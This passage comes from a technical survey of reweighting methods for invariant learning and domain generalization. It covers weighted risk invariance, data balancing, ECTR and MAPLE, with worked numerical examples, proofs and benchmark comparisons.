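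Under the same assumption, He et al. create differences between environments instead of removing them as full matching does. They apply many random weight functions to one data set, treat each weighted version as an environment, and train with an invariance penalty. They define the invariant variables S as a smallest set of features such that, given S, y is independent of the remaining features V. Random weights on x therefore leave p(y | S) unchanged but generally change p(y | V).

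Their theorem concerns a linear regression with one feature in S and one in V, where the true relationship also has a nonlinear part, g(S). It concludes that the coefficient of S varies less across the random weightings than the coefficient of V. It assumes that the weights do not affect the features' variances or correlation, and that the covariance of S with g(S) varies less than the covariance of V with g(S). Given the first assumption, a little algebra shows that the second is equivalent to the conclusion. The theorem therefore gives a condition that the method needs in order to work, but little reason to expect that the condition holds.

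In a simulation with ten features and 1,000 training samples, random weighting reduced the average error over ten test environments from 0.58 to 0.42 and the worst error from 1.15 to 0.59, compared with ordinary training. The stable learning method based on the density ratio above did slightly worse than ordinary training. Such failures occur, according to He and colleagues, because it is hard to find weights that make the features independent in a limited sample. With 30 features, a method that infers environments from the data did about as well as random weighting, with average errors of 0.415 and 0.414 respectively.

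*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, from October 2026, is the most recent work in this line. Like the random-weighting paper, with which it shares an author, it creates environments from one data set. Because it weights along the prediction, it doesn't need to assume that the features outside the causal relationship add no information about y, but it does need assumptions about the noise.

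### Cancellation by coincidence

When none of these conditions holds, the changes from reweighting can still cancel. Suppose hospital 1 refers 95% of its cancer patients and 5% of its other patients, while hospital 2 refers 50% and 10%. Among smokers, 10% of whom have cancer, the share with an appointment is then

Hospital 1: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14%

Hospital 2: 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 14%

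A smoker with an appointment has a 68% chance of cancer at hospital 1 and a 36% chance at hospital 2. But appointments are equally common among smokers at both hospitals, so matching leaves the cancer rate among smokers at 10%.

The coincidence does not hold for non-smokers. If 1% of them have cancer, matching lowers their rate at hospital 2 to 0.81%. With a binary label and one yes-or-no spurious feature, cancellation can be exact at only one value of p(y given x_inv), unless the feature is uninformative at hospital 2 or depends on the label in the same way at both hospitals. Approximate cancellation is more likely. For example, if hospital 2 referred 11% of its other patients instead of 10%, the weighted rate among smokers would be 9.8%. An analyst who does not know x_inv cannot count on either exact or approximate cancellation.

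### The same rule for adjustment sets

A similar rule applies to estimating the effect of a treatment from observational data. The analyst has to adjust for a set of covariates, and the set is valid if, given those covariates, the treatment is independent of the outcomes a person would have with and without treatment. The analyst cannot tell from the data which sets are valid, and different sets can give different estimates.

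Ghosh and Rothenhäusler (2026) illustrate the problem with two simulations in *Which Covariates to Adjust for?* In one, two covariates both influence treatment and outcome. Nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95.8% of the time when the analysis adjusted for both covariates, but never when it adjusted for the first alone. In the other simulation, the second covariate is a collider of two hidden variables, one of which influences the treatment and the other the outcome. Adjusting for the first covariate alone then gave 94.5% coverage, while adjusting for both gave 0%.

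Ghosh and Rothenhäusler reweight the population until all the candidate sets give the same average effect, using the smallest change of distribution that achieves this. They allow the weights to depend only on covariates that all the candidate sets share. Such weights are constant given any one of the sets, so a set that was valid before weighting remains valid afterwards. If at least one candidate is valid, the common answer is the true effect in the reweighted population. They also prove that arbitrary weights on all the covariates may not preserve validity. In some cases such weights leave no valid candidate, and the common answer then has no causal meaning. Agreement between candidate sets after weighting, like agreement between environments, is not evidence that the answer is right.

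A drawback of restricting the weights is that the answer applies to a different population. In the simulation with the collider, the average of the shared covariate moves from 0 to about −1.2, and the average effect falls from 1 to 0.41. The method also works only if the differences between the candidates' estimates vary with the shared covariates. If one candidate gives a larger effect than another at every value of those covariates, no weights can make their estimates agree.

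### Checks when the invariant features are unknown

An analyst with labels from several environments can first test for covariate shift, for example by fitting a flexible model of y given x to the pooled data and checking whether adding the environment as an input improves predictions on held-out data. If it does, p(y given x) differs across environments, and matching on all of x can change an invariant relationship. If it does not, covariate shift is plausible, and matching on all of x would remove the differences between environments that a search for invariant features needs. Neither result favours full matching before such a search.

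It is safer to choose a candidate set of features and compute the weights from that set alone. Such weights cannot change the relationship between y and the set, whether or not that relationship is invariant. Each candidate set needs its own weights, because weights computed from a larger set can make a smaller one look invariant, as the cue and difficulty example shows. Weighted risk invariance applies the same idea to features that a model learns during training.

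If the weights already depend on other features, the analyst can compare the average weight across labels among cases with similar values of the candidate features. A difference means that the weights change the relationship between the candidate features and y. Finding no difference doesn't show that the candidate set is invariant, because the full input always passes this check. The analyst can also test whether the remaining features improve predictions of y within the environment that will receive the weights. If they don't, weights based on those features don't change that relationship. However, this is a test of conditional independence, which Xu and colleagues point out is particularly hard to test.

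*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* uses held-out data to test whether a fitted model g is the causal predictor of a continuous outcome. The statistic is n T(g) divided by the variance of the squared errors, and the test rejects the hypothesis that g is the causal predictor at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 0.461. Passing is weak evidence that g is causal, since any predictor with constant error can pass, including the least-squares prediction in the jointly normal example.

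Selecting features after weighting also requires care, because the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common score that balances a model's fit against its number of parameters, uses the likelihood of the unweighted data. Chen and Shpitser (2026), in *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions*, propose a version for weighted data. They prove that, for a broad class of models, it selects the model that is correct for the weighted distribution in large samples, even when the weights are estimates. With the naive weights of the binary example, the correct model of y given x_inv for that distribution would still put p(y = 1 given x_inv = 1) at 0.464 instead of 0.75.

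## Weighting by the invariant features alone

Weights that depend only on x_inv can give two environments the same distribution of x_inv without changing p(y given x_inv). *Weighted Risk Invariance for Density-Aware Domain Generalization*, a 2023 workshop paper by Wong, Gleason and colleagues, presented a learning method based on such weights, called weighted risk invariance (WRI). WRI weights every pair of environments so that their distributions of x_inv match, then requires the model to have equal weighted losses in both. The 2024 paper with the footnote on naive weights gives the proofs and the main experiments.

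### Why the invariant predictor passes

For environments i and j, the weights have to satisfy

α(x_inv) p_i(x_inv) = β(x_inv) p_j(x_inv)

This is double weighting with x_inv in place of the full input. A model f has weighted risk invariance if

E_i[α(x_inv) ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_j[β(x_inv) ℓ(f(x), y)]

Wong and colleagues prove that every model that ignores the spurious features has this property. For such a model, the data model turns the left side into

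Σ α(x_inv) p_i(x_inv) p(y given x_inv) p_i(x_spu given y) ℓ(f(x_inv), y)

Neither the weight nor the loss involves x_spu, so the sum over x_spu affects only p_i(x_spu given y), which adds up to 1. This step would fail if the weight depended on x_spu. Writing r(x_inv) for the model's expected loss at x_inv, what remains is

Σ α(x_inv) p_i(x_inv) r(x_inv)

The same steps reduce the right side to Σ β(x_inv) p_j(x_inv) r(x_inv). Since p(y given x_inv) is the same in every environment, so is r, and the condition on the weights makes the two sums equal.

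In the example with easy and hard cases, the invariant predictor is wrong in 5% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, which gives errors of 9% in environment A and 21% in B. The weights of 4 and 1/4 that brought B's error down to 9% were ratio weights. Density weights instead multiply each case by the share of its difficulty level in the other environment:

A: 0.8 × 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.8 × 25% = 4.8%

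B: 0.2 × 0.8 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.2 × 25% = 4.8%

Dividing by the total weight of 0.32 gives 15%, the error for equal numbers of easy and hard cases.

Colour is equally reliable in easy and hard cases, so ratio weights leave the colour predictor's errors at 14% in A and 16% in B, while density weights change them to 4.48% and 5.12%. After weighting, the colour predictor has unequal risks and the invariant predictor has equal ones, which reverses their ranking under V-REx.

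### The objective, and where V-REx and IRM fail

Wong and colleagues use density weights. Let R_ij(f) be the loss in environment i with each example weighted by p_j(x_inv). They minimise

Σ R_e(f) + λ Σ (R_ij(f) − R_ji(f))²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different environments. With equal weights for all examples, the penalty is the V-REx penalty up to a constant.

More data do not help V-REx under invariant covariate shift, because the invariant predictor has unequal risks across environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) observes that risk extrapolation needs the variance of y given the chosen features to be invariant, whereas IRM needs only an invariant mean. Even an invariant variance is not enough to equalize the risks here, because the average variance still depends on the mix of cases in each environment.

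Two favourable results for V-REx come from problems without this difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) reports that, with suitable settings, REx handles more covariate shift than IRM on coloured digits. A quarter of the labels in that data set are wrong regardless of the mix of digits, so changing the mix does not change the best possible risk. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) proves that V-REx and IRMv1 can both recover the invariant predictor in a linear model where the noise is even and only the other feature shifts.

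The invariant predictor satisfies the IRM condition under any mix, so IRM's difficulty is how much data it needs. IRMv1 penalises the average gradient in each environment, and a violation that affects only a few examples barely changes that average. Wong and colleagues illustrate this by simulating two environments and moving their x_inv centres from 0 to 2 units apart. Among classifiers that use the spurious feature slightly and have nearly optimal training loss, the smallest IRM penalty changed considerably as the distance grew, while the smallest WRI penalty changed less.

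Yoshida and Slavakis prove a related limitation of IRMv1. If a model's total training loss is at most δ, its squared gradient in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. A model that achieves a low training loss by using colour therefore also has a small penalty. A similar bound applies to WRI. If no weight exceeds M, both weighted losses are at most Mδ, so their squared difference is at most M²δ². Both penalties therefore have little effect on a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly.

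Small differences in risk also make λ hard to choose. A predictor that follows the cue in easy cases and colour in hard ones has errors of 6.8% in A and 13.8% in B, both lower than the invariant predictor's. Its density-weighted errors are 3.04% and 3.36%, so λ must exceed about 4,600 before the objective ranks the invariant predictor higher. Wong and colleagues report that their penalty varies so much in size that λ is hard to choose even when the true density is known.

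### What equal weighted risks can rule out

The proof above shows that models without spurious features pass. To show that other models fail, Wong and colleagues assume a linear model with normal noise:

y = w*·x_inv + ε

x_spu = μ_i y + η

The variance of ε is the same in every environment, while μ_i and the covariance of η may differ. Their Theorem 1 concerns linear predictors and the squared loss. If there are more environments than spurious features and the environments are in general position, a predictor whose weighted risks are equal in every pair of environments must give the spurious features a coefficient of zero.

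The proof expands the squared loss. The weights equalise every term that involves only x_inv and y, so these terms cancel between the two environments. For each pair, this leaves

w_spu·(S_ij − S_ji) w_spu + γ (c_ij − c_ji)·w_spu = 0

S_ij contains the weighted second moments of the spurious features in environment i, c_ij is twice the weighted average of their product with y, and γ depends on the coefficients of x_inv. General position means that, for any γ and any non-zero vector v, the vectors (S_ij − S_ji)v + γ(c_ij − c_ji) over all pairs (i, j) span the space of spurious features. Then no non-zero w_spu can satisfy all the equations. The condition rules out trivial cases such as weights that are zero everywhere.

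Wong and colleagues prove that general position holds with probability 1 for ratio weights. For other weights, including the density weights they use, they only conjecture it.

With one spurious feature, the theorem's wording would allow two environments, but the definition of general position requires more than two pairs and hence at least three environments. The earlier linear example, in which all weights on x_inv are 1, shows that two are too few. Suppose the coefficient m in x_spu = m y + noise is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The prediction (x_inv + x_spu)/2 then has a mean squared error of 0.5 in both, whereas the invariant predictor's error is 1, so WRI would prefer (x_inv + x_spu)/2 at any λ. A third environment with m = 0 would reveal the problem, because the error of (x_inv + x_spu)/2 there is 1.5.

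The theorem is also limited to linear predictors. A more flexible model can use colour in opposite ways in easy and hard cases, so that the effects on the weighted risk cancel. The table gives one such model's predicted probability that the label agrees with the cue.

| Cases | Colour agrees with cue | Colour disagrees with cue | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.868 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
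| Hard | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With ratio weights that match B to A, this model's squared error is 0.0805 in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Its unweighted errors add up to 0.216, compared with 0.235 for the invariant predictor, and no value of λ can reverse that ranking. If colour matched the label only 10% of the time, its error in hard cases would be 0.240, compared with 0.188 for the invariant predictor.

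Adding environments does not solve this problem if ratio weights match them all to A, because every comparison then uses A's mix of easy and hard cases. Density weights use a different mix for each pair, so a third environment with equal numbers of easy and hard cases and a different colour rate would add a separate condition. The two conditions make the model's risk at each difficulty independent of how well colour matches the label. The risk then equals what it would be if colour carried no information, and the invariant predictor minimises that risk. Although the probability-1 guarantee is for ratio weights, density weights can rule out more models in this example.

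### Learning the weights without knowing the invariant features

WRI needs the density of x_inv to compute its weights, but the learner is still trying to find x_inv. Wong and colleagues therefore compute the weights from the model's current representation Φ(x) and alternate between updating the model and updating the weights.

Their informal argument is that weights computed from Φ(x) cannot change p(y | Φ(x)). If this relationship differs between two environments, it still differs after weighting, and the bad candidate is detectable wherever the environments overlap. For example, after weighting by the cue alone, the label still agrees with the cue 91% of the time in A and 79% in B.

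This argument concerns the whole conditional distribution, whereas WRI compares only the average loss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this difference and explain that equal risks are easier to impose in practice. The model in the table above has the same average loss in each environment even though the conditional distribution differs.

Computing the weights from a learned representation creates another way to pass. If Φ(x) never takes the same value in two environments, all the density weights are zero and so is the penalty. Wong and colleagues add a term to discourage this. With d_e for the density model of environment e and κ for the strength of the new term, the full loss is

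Σ R_e(f) + λ Σ (R_ij(f; d_j) − R_ji(f; d_i))² + κ Σ E_e[−log d_e(Φ(x))]

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take a small batch of examples from every environment and update the prediction model, holding the density models fixed.
2. After a set number of these updates, hold the prediction model fixed and update the density models several times on the same loss.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

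Wong and colleagues offer no guarantee that this procedure converges to the invariant features. One concern is that the general-purpose density model is a neural network whose bounded outputs need not integrate to 1. Suppose A's density model outputs 7/8 everywhere and B's model outputs 1. The colour predictor has an error of 14% in A and 16% in B. A's model weights B's examples, so B's weighted error falls to 14%, matching A's, and the penalty vanishes. Only the last term of the loss discourages this, by adding about 0.13κ.

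The evidence that the procedure can work comes from small cases. The two-dimensional test described earlier starts from the joint density and uses a model with one adjustable scale per feature. Training shrinks the spurious feature's scale to zero, so the weights come to depend on x_inv alone.

That test used exact densities. In another test on the same kind of data, Wong and colleagues trained the density models too. After 3,000 passes through the data, the estimates followed the true density of x_inv where the environments overlapped but not elsewhere. The procedure applies each environment's density model only to examples from the other environments, so training provides little information outside the overlap. Errors there have little effect on the penalty.

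### Experiments with digits, simulations and photographs

Wong and colleagues modified the coloured digits to combine uneven label noise with a shift in x_inv. They flipped the labels of the easy digits (0, 1, 5 and 6) with probability 5% and those of the other digits with probability 25%. In the shifted version, they put 65% of the easy digits in the first training environment, 5% in the second and 30% in the test environment. They kept the environments equal in size, so easy digits make up about 78%, 6% and 36% of them, respectively.

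The first test replaced the images with two numbers, the digit and its colour, and computed the penalties of predictors that use only one of them. Without the shift, both V-REx and WRI gave the digit predictor a penalty of zero and the colour predictor a penalty of about 0.005. With the shift, the V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for the digit and 0.0004 for colour, so V-REx favoured colour. The WRI penalty was still zero for the digit and was 0.0008 for colour. This test supplies the correct features, so it evaluates the penalty but not whether the weights can be learned.

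The full method has to learn from the images. The table gives accuracy in the test environment, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Same mix of digits | Shifted mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| WRI | 75.1% | 74.7% |

A predictor that recognised every digit and ignored colour would reach about 83% without the shift and 82% with it. The drop for V-REx is large compared with its standard error of 2.3 points in each column. The drop for IRM is less certain, because its standard error with the shift is 4.7 points. Correcting the mix cannot be the only source of WRI's advantage, because WRI was already well ahead without the shift, where V-REx also gives the digit predictor a penalty of zero.

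Wong and colleagues also tested the learned densities on ordinary coloured digits by using them to detect digits flipped into unfamiliar shapes. WRI's density ranked a normal digit above a flipped one 59.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the IRM model's confidence and 50% for guessing. The densities therefore carried only a little information about shape.

A simulation by Wong and colleagues gives weaker support. It has ten invariant features, ten spurious features, five classes and four training environments. They gradually moved the centres of the invariant features further apart.

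| Spread of the centres | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx | WRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| 0.15 | 51.5% | 51.2% | 52.4% | 54.4% |
| 0.3 | 54.8% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 56.1% |

WRI was best on average over the seven spreads tested, but its lead over V-REx shrank from 3.4 points to nothing as the shift grew. If WRI's advantage came from correcting the shift, its lead should have grown. The lead may have shrunk because larger shifts reduce the overlap between environments, leaving fewer examples with useful weights.

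The methods hardly differ on real photographs. DomainBed is a collection of image classification problems in which one environment, such as one camera location or one style of drawing, is held out for testing. Average accuracy over five of its data sets was 62.0% for ordinary training, 60.1% for IRM, 61.0% for V-REx and 62.5% for WRI. Most of the gap to IRM and V-REx comes from a single data set, DomainNet. Without it, the four averages lie between 69.2% and 69.9%. Two methods without a causal motivation, Mixup and CORAL, reached 62.6% and 62.5% over all five data sets.

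These results also give little evidence about weighting by x_inv alone. To save computation, Wong and colleagues trained all methods on fixed features from an ordinary network, which they expected to contain both spurious and invariant information. They set Φ to the identity because this gave the most consistent results, so the density models took all the fixed features as input. Training could have made the density models ignore the spurious features, but the design did not require it.

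In all the digit and DomainBed experiments, Wong and colleagues selected models using validation data from the test environment. They argue that validation data from the training environments would favour models suited to those environments. But an analyst facing an unknown environment has no validation data from it, and WRI has eleven settings of its own to tune. The results therefore indicate what WRI can achieve with good settings, which an analyst might not find.

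Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later used a different protocol in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*. They chose the settings on validation data in one run and kept them for five runs. WRI did worse than V-REx on all three classification problems. Its accuracy was 70.1% against V-REx's 70.8% on photographs of faces, and 26.0% against 42.4% on a simulated problem where the spurious relationship reverses and the features become noisier. They ran WRI on frozen representations, and none of the three problems isolates a shift in x_inv with uneven noise, which is where WRI should have an advantage over V-REx. The results still suggest that WRI's advantage may not carry over to other kinds of shift.

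Neither Wong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compare naive matching directly with weighting by x_inv. The closest comparison is in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (October 2026), which learns a representation from labelled source data, estimates the density ratio in that representation and then fits a weighted predictor. As one control, it fits the same kind of predictor with weights computed from the original inputs. But the setting is ordinary covariate shift, where p(y given x) does not change, so this comparison cannot show whether naive weights destroy an invariant relationship. The learned representation may also include colour if colour predicts the label in the source data.

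It would be simple to test this directly with the modified digits by training the same model three times with the same penalty, computing the weights from digit and colour in the first run, from the digit alone in the second, and from the learned representation in the third.

### Weighted learners from 2025 and 2026

Most later methods weight examples for other reasons, and their weights do not in general preserve p(y given x_inv). The clearest case is environment-conditioned tail reweighting (ECTR), from Wang and colleagues. It is meant for data in which a spurious relationship varies between environments and the examples that contradict it are rare within each environment.

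In ECTR, a second network gives each example a score s(x), and the weight of example i in its environment is

exp(s(x_i)) / Σ exp(s(x_j))

with the sum over examples in the same environment. The predictor minimises the weighted loss plus an invariance penalty similar to that of IRMv1, computed with the same weights. The scoring network tries to increase both, while a further term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. Normalising within environments prevents one environment from dominating the others, but it does not restrict which features the scores depend on.

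Because the network computes each weight from the whole input, the weights preserve p_e(y given x) but can change p(y given x_inv). In the two-bit version of the coloured digits, suppose the network doubles the weight of examples whose colour disagrees with the digit's class, the rare cases that ECTR is designed to emphasise. For a digit from 5 to 9, the weighted probability of label 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.635 in the environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time, and to 0.667 where it matches 80% of the time. Because these probabilities differ, the digit is no longer invariant in the weighted data, which ECTR uses to compute its invariance penalty.

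Wang and colleagues present the shared weights as an advantage. On the hardest version of their simulated problem, full ECTR reached 68.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 60.5% for a variant that weights the prediction loss but computes the invariance penalty on unweighted data. By the argument above, the variant's penalty is the one that leaves an invariant relationship intact. However, the variant's weights were very unequal, with an effective sample size of 8% of the data compared with 70% for full ECTR, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. In separate runs on the same problem, strongly limiting the inequality of the weights gave an effective sample size of 99.9% and an accuracy of 69.0%, so nearly equal weights did as well as the learned ones.

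*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) improves stable learning methods that weight samples to make all features independent. It averages several sets of these weights to reduce their variance. The averaged weights are still a function of x, so averaging does not remove any dependence they have on spurious features. Under the ordinary covariate shift that these methods assume, this dependence does not change p(y given x).

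*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the same assumption. It weights clusters of examples by a combination of prediction loss, an invariance loss and density, and uses the weights to guide how new training data is generated. The invariance loss does not make the weights depend only on invariant features. If some clusters contain mostly red digits and others mostly green ones, weighting them differently can change how the label depends on the digit. The weights in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* are more like WRI's, because they depend only on the prediction of the model being examined.

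Other methods avoid the problem by weighting whole environments, since a single weight for an environment cannot change p(y given x_inv) within it. Yoshida and Slavakis (May 2025) replace the IRMv1 penalty with the average squared gradient of individual examples. They either give extra weight to the environment where this average is largest or penalise its variance across environments. However, the average is positive for the invariant predictor whenever labels are noisy, and it depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. With squared loss, it is 0.116 in A and 0.205 in B. The variance version can therefore penalise the invariant predictor, for the same reason V-REx can.

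Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, go further and drop the assumption that p(y given x_inv) is the same everywhere. Their method, from July 2026, learns one representation for predicting the label and another for describing the "style" of an environment, such as the habitat in photographs from a wildlife camera. It trains a separate classifier for each source environment on the first representation. For a new environment, it uses unlabelled inputs to find the K sources with the most similar styles and averages their classifiers' outputs with weights

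w_e ∝ exp(−d_e/τ)

where d_e is the distance between the two style distributions and τ controls how strongly the nearest sources dominate.

The method weights the classifiers only after training them, so the weights cannot distort the data each classifier learned from. Its guarantee instead assumes that environments with similar styles have similar relationships between features and label. For example, hospitals with similar patient records would have similar risks of disease for patients with the same features. Jiang and colleagues report gains in accuracy on satellite images and wildlife photographs. The method is most useful when no fully invariant relationship exists, a case that WRI's data model excludes.

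## Experiments on data balancing, where reweighting also creates unwanted dependence

Joint data balancing is a common way to stop a model from relying on a known nuisance attribute, such as the background of a photograph. The analyst records the attribute z for every training example and gives an example with label y the weight

w(y, z) = p(y) p(z) / p(y, z)

Combinations of label and attribute that are more common than they would be under independence get weights below 1, and rarer ones get weights above 1. The weighted distribution is

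q(x, y, z) = p(x given y, z) p(y) p(z)

so the label and the attribute are independent in it.

Unlike naive matching, joint balancing works within one data set, requires the analyst to know the attribute in advance, and uses the label, so it deliberately changes p(y given x). *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can still have unintended effects on other relationships.

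### Altered digits and product reviews

In one task, the label causes the features. A network must distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in images whose top part consists of coloured noise. In the correlated training set, the noise is red in 95% of images of low digits and 10% of images of high digits.

In another task, the features cause the label. A language model predicts from the text of an Amazon review whether readers found it helpful. Schrouff and colleagues added an attribute by attaching the suffix "xxxx" or "yyyy" to common words such as "the" and "my", and linked the choice of suffix to the label through a hidden common cause. The comparison model used class balancing, which makes the two labels equally common but does not remove their link with the suffix.

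| | Digits, correlated | Digits, jointly balanced | Reviews, class balanced | Reviews, jointly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's own training distribution | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.658 | 0.574 |
| Accuracy on data with no link between y and z | 0.717 | 0.880 | 0.558 | 0.583 |
| Worst-group accuracy on the same data | 0.380 | 0.836 | 0.092 | 0.399 |
| Accuracy of recovering z from the model's representation | 0.996 | 0.486 | 0.690 | 0.545 |

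Balancing worked well for the digits. Worst-group accuracy more than doubled, and a classifier could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal representation. However, the balanced training set was as large as the correlated one, whereas reweighting the correlated set would have required weights of up to 9.5 and reduced the effective sample size to about 26% of the actual size.

For the reviews, balancing also reduced the dependence on the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues consider the drop from 0.658 to 0.574 a large loss in performance in return. But each model was evaluated on its own training distribution, and the suffixes help predict the label only in the class-balanced one. On data without the link, the jointly balanced model does slightly better, by a margin not much larger than the variation between runs. Their derivation and an experiment with an added penalty are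 stronger evidence that balancing discards useful information.

### How the useful features come to depend on the attribute

Write x_inv for the features that are related to the label but have no causal link to z. In the review task these are independent of z before balancing. The distribution of x_inv at a given z is

p(x_inv given z) = Σ p(x_inv given y, z) p(y given z)

with the sum over labels. Both factors vary with z, because the label is a common effect of the text and the hidden cause behind the suffixes. In the original data the two variations offset each other exactly. Balancing gives

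q(x_inv given z) = Σ p(x_inv given y, z) p(y)

Data balancing replaces p(y given z) with p(y) and leaves the other factor unchanged, so nothing offsets the remaining variation. Naive matching breaks an invariant relationship in a similar way.

For example, suppose half of all reviews are detailed and half have z = 1, independently of each other. Readers find 10% of reviews helpful if they are neither detailed nor have z = 1. Detail adds 50 percentage points to this, and z = 1 adds 30. Among reviews with z = 1, 69% of the helpful ones and 14% of the unhelpful ones are detailed. Since 65% of reviews with z = 1 are helpful, the overall share of detailed reviews is

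0.65 × 69% + 0.35 × 14% = 50%

After balancing, helpful and unhelpful reviews count equally, and the share falls to 42%. Among reviews with z = 0, it rises to 58%. The chance that a detailed review is helpful also rises, from 75% to 77.5%. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation. Using a statistical test after balancing, they found no remaining dependence between y and z but strong evidence of a new dependence between x_inv and z.

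Suppose the analyst adds a penalty that forces the model's prediction to be independent of z. In the original data, the penalty does not reduce accuracy, because a prediction based on detail is already independent of z and is right 75% of the time. In the balanced data, any prediction that varies with detail also varies with z, so the only prediction from detail that satisfies the penalty is a constant, which is right half the time.

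On the real review data, Schrouff and colleagues trained models with a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions. They tried several penalty strengths and tested the models under different links between label and suffix. On the original data, medium to high strengths made accuracy nearly constant across the tests. Balancing the data undermined the penalty, as medium strengths then made accuracy less constant, and accuracy was lower overall at similar strengths.

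The advice is the opposite when the label causes the features. In the correlated data, digit shape depends on colour because both are related to the label, and balancing removes this dependence. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) combines the same weights with an MMD penalty for this case. The paper shows that the penalty alone gives biased estimates, while the weights alone tend to give variable ones.

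### When balancing is enough

Schrouff and colleagues give sufficient conditions in their Corollary 4.3. Let r be all the features other than x_inv. In the original data,

- r must be independent of y and x_inv, given z;
- x_inv must be independent of z, given y.

The distribution after balancing is then

q(x_inv, r, y) = Σ p(r given z) p(z) p(x_inv given y) p(y) = p(r) p(x_inv, y)

where the sum runs over the values of z. The features in r carry no information about the label, and p(y given x_inv) is the same as before. The best predictor on the balanced data is therefore risk invariant, and optimal, in every distribution that differs from the original only in how z depends on y.

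The altered digits satisfy both conditions. The reviews do not, because text and suffix are dependent given the label. The general identity for weights gives the same result from another direction. At a given x_inv and y, the average balancing weight is

E[w given x_inv, y] = Σ p(z given x_inv, y) p(z) / p(z given y)

If x_inv is independent of z given y, the two conditional probabilities cancel and the average is 1 for every label. These weights therefore preserve p(y given x_inv) even though they depend on the label.

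Two further versions of the digits violate the condition on r. In one, the position of a green cross (left or right) is also related to the label. A model trained after balancing on colour had an accuracy of 0.769 on the balanced data but 0.647 on data where neither colour nor the cross is related to the label. In the other, the noise has one colour if y or z equals 1 and another if both are 0. Balancing makes y and z independent, but the noise colour still partly predicts the label, which is 1 with probability 2/3 under the first colour and always 0 under the second. Accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.672, and worst-group accuracy was zero.

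*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this last problem. One of its examples has two features, y − z plus noise and y + z plus noise. Their sum is 2y plus noise, which does not involve z, but after balancing, a model can still weight them unequally, which leaves some of z in its prediction. Puli and colleagues therefore look for a representation of the inputs such that, in the balanced data, z adds no information about y once the representation is known. They prove that the resulting predictor does at least as well as one that ignores the inputs, however the link between y and z changes.

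It is hard to tell from a trained model which condition has failed. Schrouff and colleagues balanced photographs of celebrities on blond hair and perceived gender, which raised worst-group accuracy from 0.314 to 0.674, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.839. Pre-training the network on other images helped only a little. Training on the original data with an added penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.146. They had seen the same pattern in the digits with the green cross. They concluded that another confounder was probably involved, but they could not identify it.

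### Learned weights that create invariance

Reweighting can also produce an invariant model without attribute labels on the training examples. *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces MAPLE, which learns a weight for each training example. An inner step trains a model on the weighted examples, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce an invariance objective, such as that of IRMv1 or V-REx, on separate validation data. The validation data are unweighted, so the weights affect what the model learns but cannot alter the relationships used to check it, as naive matching weights can.

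In their conference slides, *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Domain Generalization* (2022), Zhou and colleagues give a weight that achieves this in theory:

w(x, y) = p(x_inv, y) p(x_spu) / p(x_inv, x_spu, y)

The weight leaves the joint distribution of x_inv and y unchanged and makes x_spu independent of both. A weighted linear regression with an intercept then gives the spurious features a coefficient of zero. The weight exists if every combination of x_inv, x_spu and y has positive probability.

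The formula simplifies to p(x_spu) / p(x_spu given x_inv, y). Under the data model for the hospitals, where x_spu depends only on y within each environment, this is the joint balancing weight with x_spu as the nuisance attribute. Balancing can therefore still work when some features cause the label. It runs into trouble in the reviews because the suffix shares a hidden cause with the label instead of being an effect of it. The full formula would work there too, because it also accounts for the text, but computing it requires knowing x_inv.

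MAPLE has to find suitable weights without that knowledge. The proof that it succeeds assumes unlimited data and an invariance objective that is lowest for the best predictor based on x_inv alone. The second assumption fails for V-REx in the example with easy and hard cases. For finite data, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the number of possible weightings but not on the size of the network. Suppose the objective is an average loss, each training weight can take only two values, and a tenth of the data is used for validation. The margin in the bound is then already about 3.5 times the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is of little use for freely chosen weights.

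The experimental results are much better than this bound suggests. On CIFARMNIST, a set of images that combine an object with a digit, ordinary training reached 39.5% test accuracy, IRM 51.3% and MAPLE 82.9%. Training on data without the spurious feature gave 83.7%. On ColoredObject, a similar test with coloured backgrounds, MAPLE reached 87.4%, but so did SparseIRM, a version of IRM that uses only part of the network.

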